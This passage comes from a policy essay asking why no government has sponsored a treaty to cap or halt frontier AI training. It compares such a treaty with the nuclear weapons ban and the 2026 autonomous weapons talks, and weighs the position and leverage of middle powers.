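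Doubts about verification and definitions seem to have had little to do with the lack of a sponsor so far, since governments often agree to negotiate before they agree on terms. The countries discussing autonomous weapons, for example, have now agreed to start drafting without settling which weapons to forbid and which only to regulate. Such doubts would slow down negotiations on a cap or a halt once they began, and may well cause a future negotiation between the United States and China to fail.

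### The price of sponsoring a treaty

A retired minister can sign a letter with almost no effort or risk, and a serving prime minister can sign a declaration without changing any law. A government that sponsors a cap or a halt, however, has to draft a text, assign diplomats to it for years, win votes and answer for the consequences at home. It also has to accept that other governments, possibly including powerful allies, will work against it.

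A treaty commits a government to more than a letter does, and this difference fits the overall pattern of support. Texts that oblige nobody to do anything have many signatures, fewer governments back the specific promises made in Paris, and none backs a binding limit. But this explanation partly restates the pattern, and it doesn't show why these proposals lack sponsors when some other treaties, which also commit governments to more than letters do, find them.

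The six governments that proposed the nuclear ban talks in 2016 took on the burdens of sponsorship despite heavy lobbying by nuclear powers. To show that such burdens prevent a halt, someone would have to explain why sponsoring one is harder, or less rewarding, than sponsoring a ban on weapons that those powers rely on for their defence.

### Two weapons treaties compared

Negotiators on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, met in Geneva in November 2026 after 13 years of talks. They met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that the parties agreed to "launch the elaboration" of an international instrument over the next two years. Some countries had objected to the word "negotiate". The agreement leaves open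 whether the instrument will be legally binding, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down".

Most governments had wanted a stronger outcome. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporters mid-conference in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. They would make up more than three-quarters of the convention's parties if all of them belonged to it. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the weaker outcome to opposition from the United States and Russia. The majority would have won a vote easily, but the consensus rule let two determined states block the stronger outcome.

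| | Nuclear weapons ban | Autonomous weapons | Compute cap or halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Six governments in 2016 | Over 70 states declared themselves ready to negotiate binding rules in September 2026 | None |
| Decisions | By vote in the General Assembly | By consensus | No forum yet |
| States with the technology | Stayed out | Took part and weakened the mandate | The United States and China have proposed no limits |
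| Position in December 2026 | In force, with no nuclear-armed members | Two years to draft an instrument | No negotiations |

A sponsor of a halt would face the same choice of forum as a sponsor of a weapons ban. The General Assembly could produce a strict treaty without the United States and China, while a forum that works by consensus could keep both countries involved but produce very little. A weak agreement would be a bigger problem for a halt than for a weapons ban, because if it permitted continued training, it would not prevent superintelligence.

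The governments that sponsored the nuclear ban in 2016 knew that the nuclear-armed states opposed it, but they went ahead, hoping to make the weapons less acceptable. A government could try to do the same with superintelligence. This also weakens the common argument that nobody sponsors a halt because it would be useless without the leading AI powers.

Two differences from the nuclear weapons ban help explain why no government has sponsored a cap or a halt. The ban's sponsors had already given up nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it required little new of them, while a halt would require a country to give up future AI that its companies and hospitals might want. The second difference is that no superintelligence exists, whereas everyone has seen what nuclear weapons do, and armies already use AI in choosing targets. General Christopher Musa, Nigeria's defence minister,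 told a forum on autonomous weapons that "these technologies already exist", as quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). A minister can accept that superintelligence is a risk and still rank it below dangers that are already killing people.

Proposals for a halt may also be too recent to have won government sponsors. Campaigners began drafting treaties for one only in 2023. At the pace of the autonomous weapons talks, governments would agree to start drafting a treaty themselves in 2036.

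### Small and middle powers

A country without a leading AI developer cannot win the race in the two-state game. It would suffer in a catastrophe that others caused, and the winner might dominate it even if catastrophe were avoided. Such countries therefore seem like the natural sponsors of a halt.

Many governments have something to lose from a cap. France has Mistral, Canada has Cohere, and Norway is looking to expand its computing power. Countries with no AI companies still have businesses that use American models and expect better ones. Under a cap like MIRI's, those businesses would keep the existing models but miss most of the improvements.

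They also depend on the United States for chips, cloud services and often defence, and Trump has rejected global control of AI in a speech to the UN General Assembly. A government might reasonably fear retaliation if it led a campaign against his policy. This is difficult to test, because a government with that fear would have little reason to say so.

The existing drafts offer middle powers little influence. MIRI's agreement would let the United States and China set the rules while other members attended discussions without a vote. A middle power would have to put its diplomatic effort into a system controlled by two larger countries, or write a different text. *A Narrow Path* offers middle powers more, through its international laboratory, but doesn't guarantee them a share in all the results.

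Finally, few countries regularly sponsor such treaties, and those that do are busy. Nigeria, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Mexico and the Philippines co-sponsored the forum on autonomous weapons at which Musa spoke. Nigeria, Austria, Brazil and Mexico had also proposed the 2016 resolution on nuclear weapons. These governments know how to build a majority against the wishes of great powers. Campaigners looking for a first sponsor might do better to approach them than another hundred legislators in London, but their disarmament diplomats have two years of work ahead on autonomous weapons.

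Smaller countries do have some leverage:

- **Votes.** No state has a veto in the General Assembly, so a majority there could open negotiations over American and Chinese objections, as it did for nuclear weapons. It could not make either country join.
- **Markets.** A group of countries could refuse to admit models from companies that trained above an agreed limit. A company could still develop such models for its own research, or sell them elsewhere.
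- **Supply chains.** If the Netherlands restricted exports of ASML's machines, or Taiwan restricted exports of TSMC's chips, the supply of new chips would fall, but the chips already in data centres would keep working.
- **Conditions.** A treaty could take effect only once the United States and China had both ratified it. Other countries could then sign without the risk of halting alone, though either power could delay the treaty indefinitely.

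The chip supply chain gives governments by far the most leverage over the leading companies, but it is also the hardest leverage to use. The Netherlands would damage one of its most valuable companies and defy Washington. Taiwan relies on American support against China, and it couldn't sponsor a General Assembly resolution anyway because it is not a UN member. UN votes are much easier to use, and they would at least show which governments are willing to support a limit publicly.

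### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Disbelief, fear of China and economic stakes all remain plausible reasons why the United States has not sponsored a cap or a halt. Trump gave the first two almost together, and his support for data centres is consistent with the third. The reasons may also reinforce each other, since a politician with a large stake in AI has a motive to doubt the warnings about it. The idea that the government simply does what the leading AI companies want is harder to defend after September.

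Less is known about China's reasons. It supports an international body to govern AI and objects to American chip controls, but it has not proposed a limit on training. This could be because it hopes to catch up, doubts the risk, or sees no point in offering a deal Washington would refuse.

Small and middle powers have most likely held back because sponsoring a treaty is burdensome, nobody has yet seen the danger it would address, and the campaign is only three years old. If so, some of them may eventually sponsor one even if the American position does not change.

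Some future events would help to tell these explanations apart:

| Event | Explanation it would favour |
|---|---|
| China offers a joint cap with inspections, and the United States agrees to talks | Fear of losing a race |
| The United States refuses the same offer and repeats that the warnings are exaggerated | Disbelief |
| A president accepts that the risk is serious but refuses the offer to protect the industry | Economic stakes |
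| Successful trials of chip inspections lead a government to propose a cap | Doubts about verification |
| Middle powers sponsor a cap soon after Washington drops its objections | Fear of American retaliation |
| Middle powers sponsor a cap after an AI accident that kills people | Disbelief, or the low priority of unseen risks |

Any of these could have more than one cause. A fatal accident would also alarm voters and make AI companies less popular, so a government that acted afterwards might be responding to either. The offer from China would be the most informative, because it would remove the fear of halting alone and leave the other objections in place.

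Congress will provide an earlier test of how much Trump's personal disbelief explains American policy. Parekh reports that Democrats will control both houses from January 2027. Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the party in the House, said in September that Congress should act so that "we can slow down". Only the president can open treaty negotiations, and he can veto a bill, but a Democratic majority could at least bring a national cap to a vote. If it doesn't try, Trump's disbelief will explain less than it now appears to.
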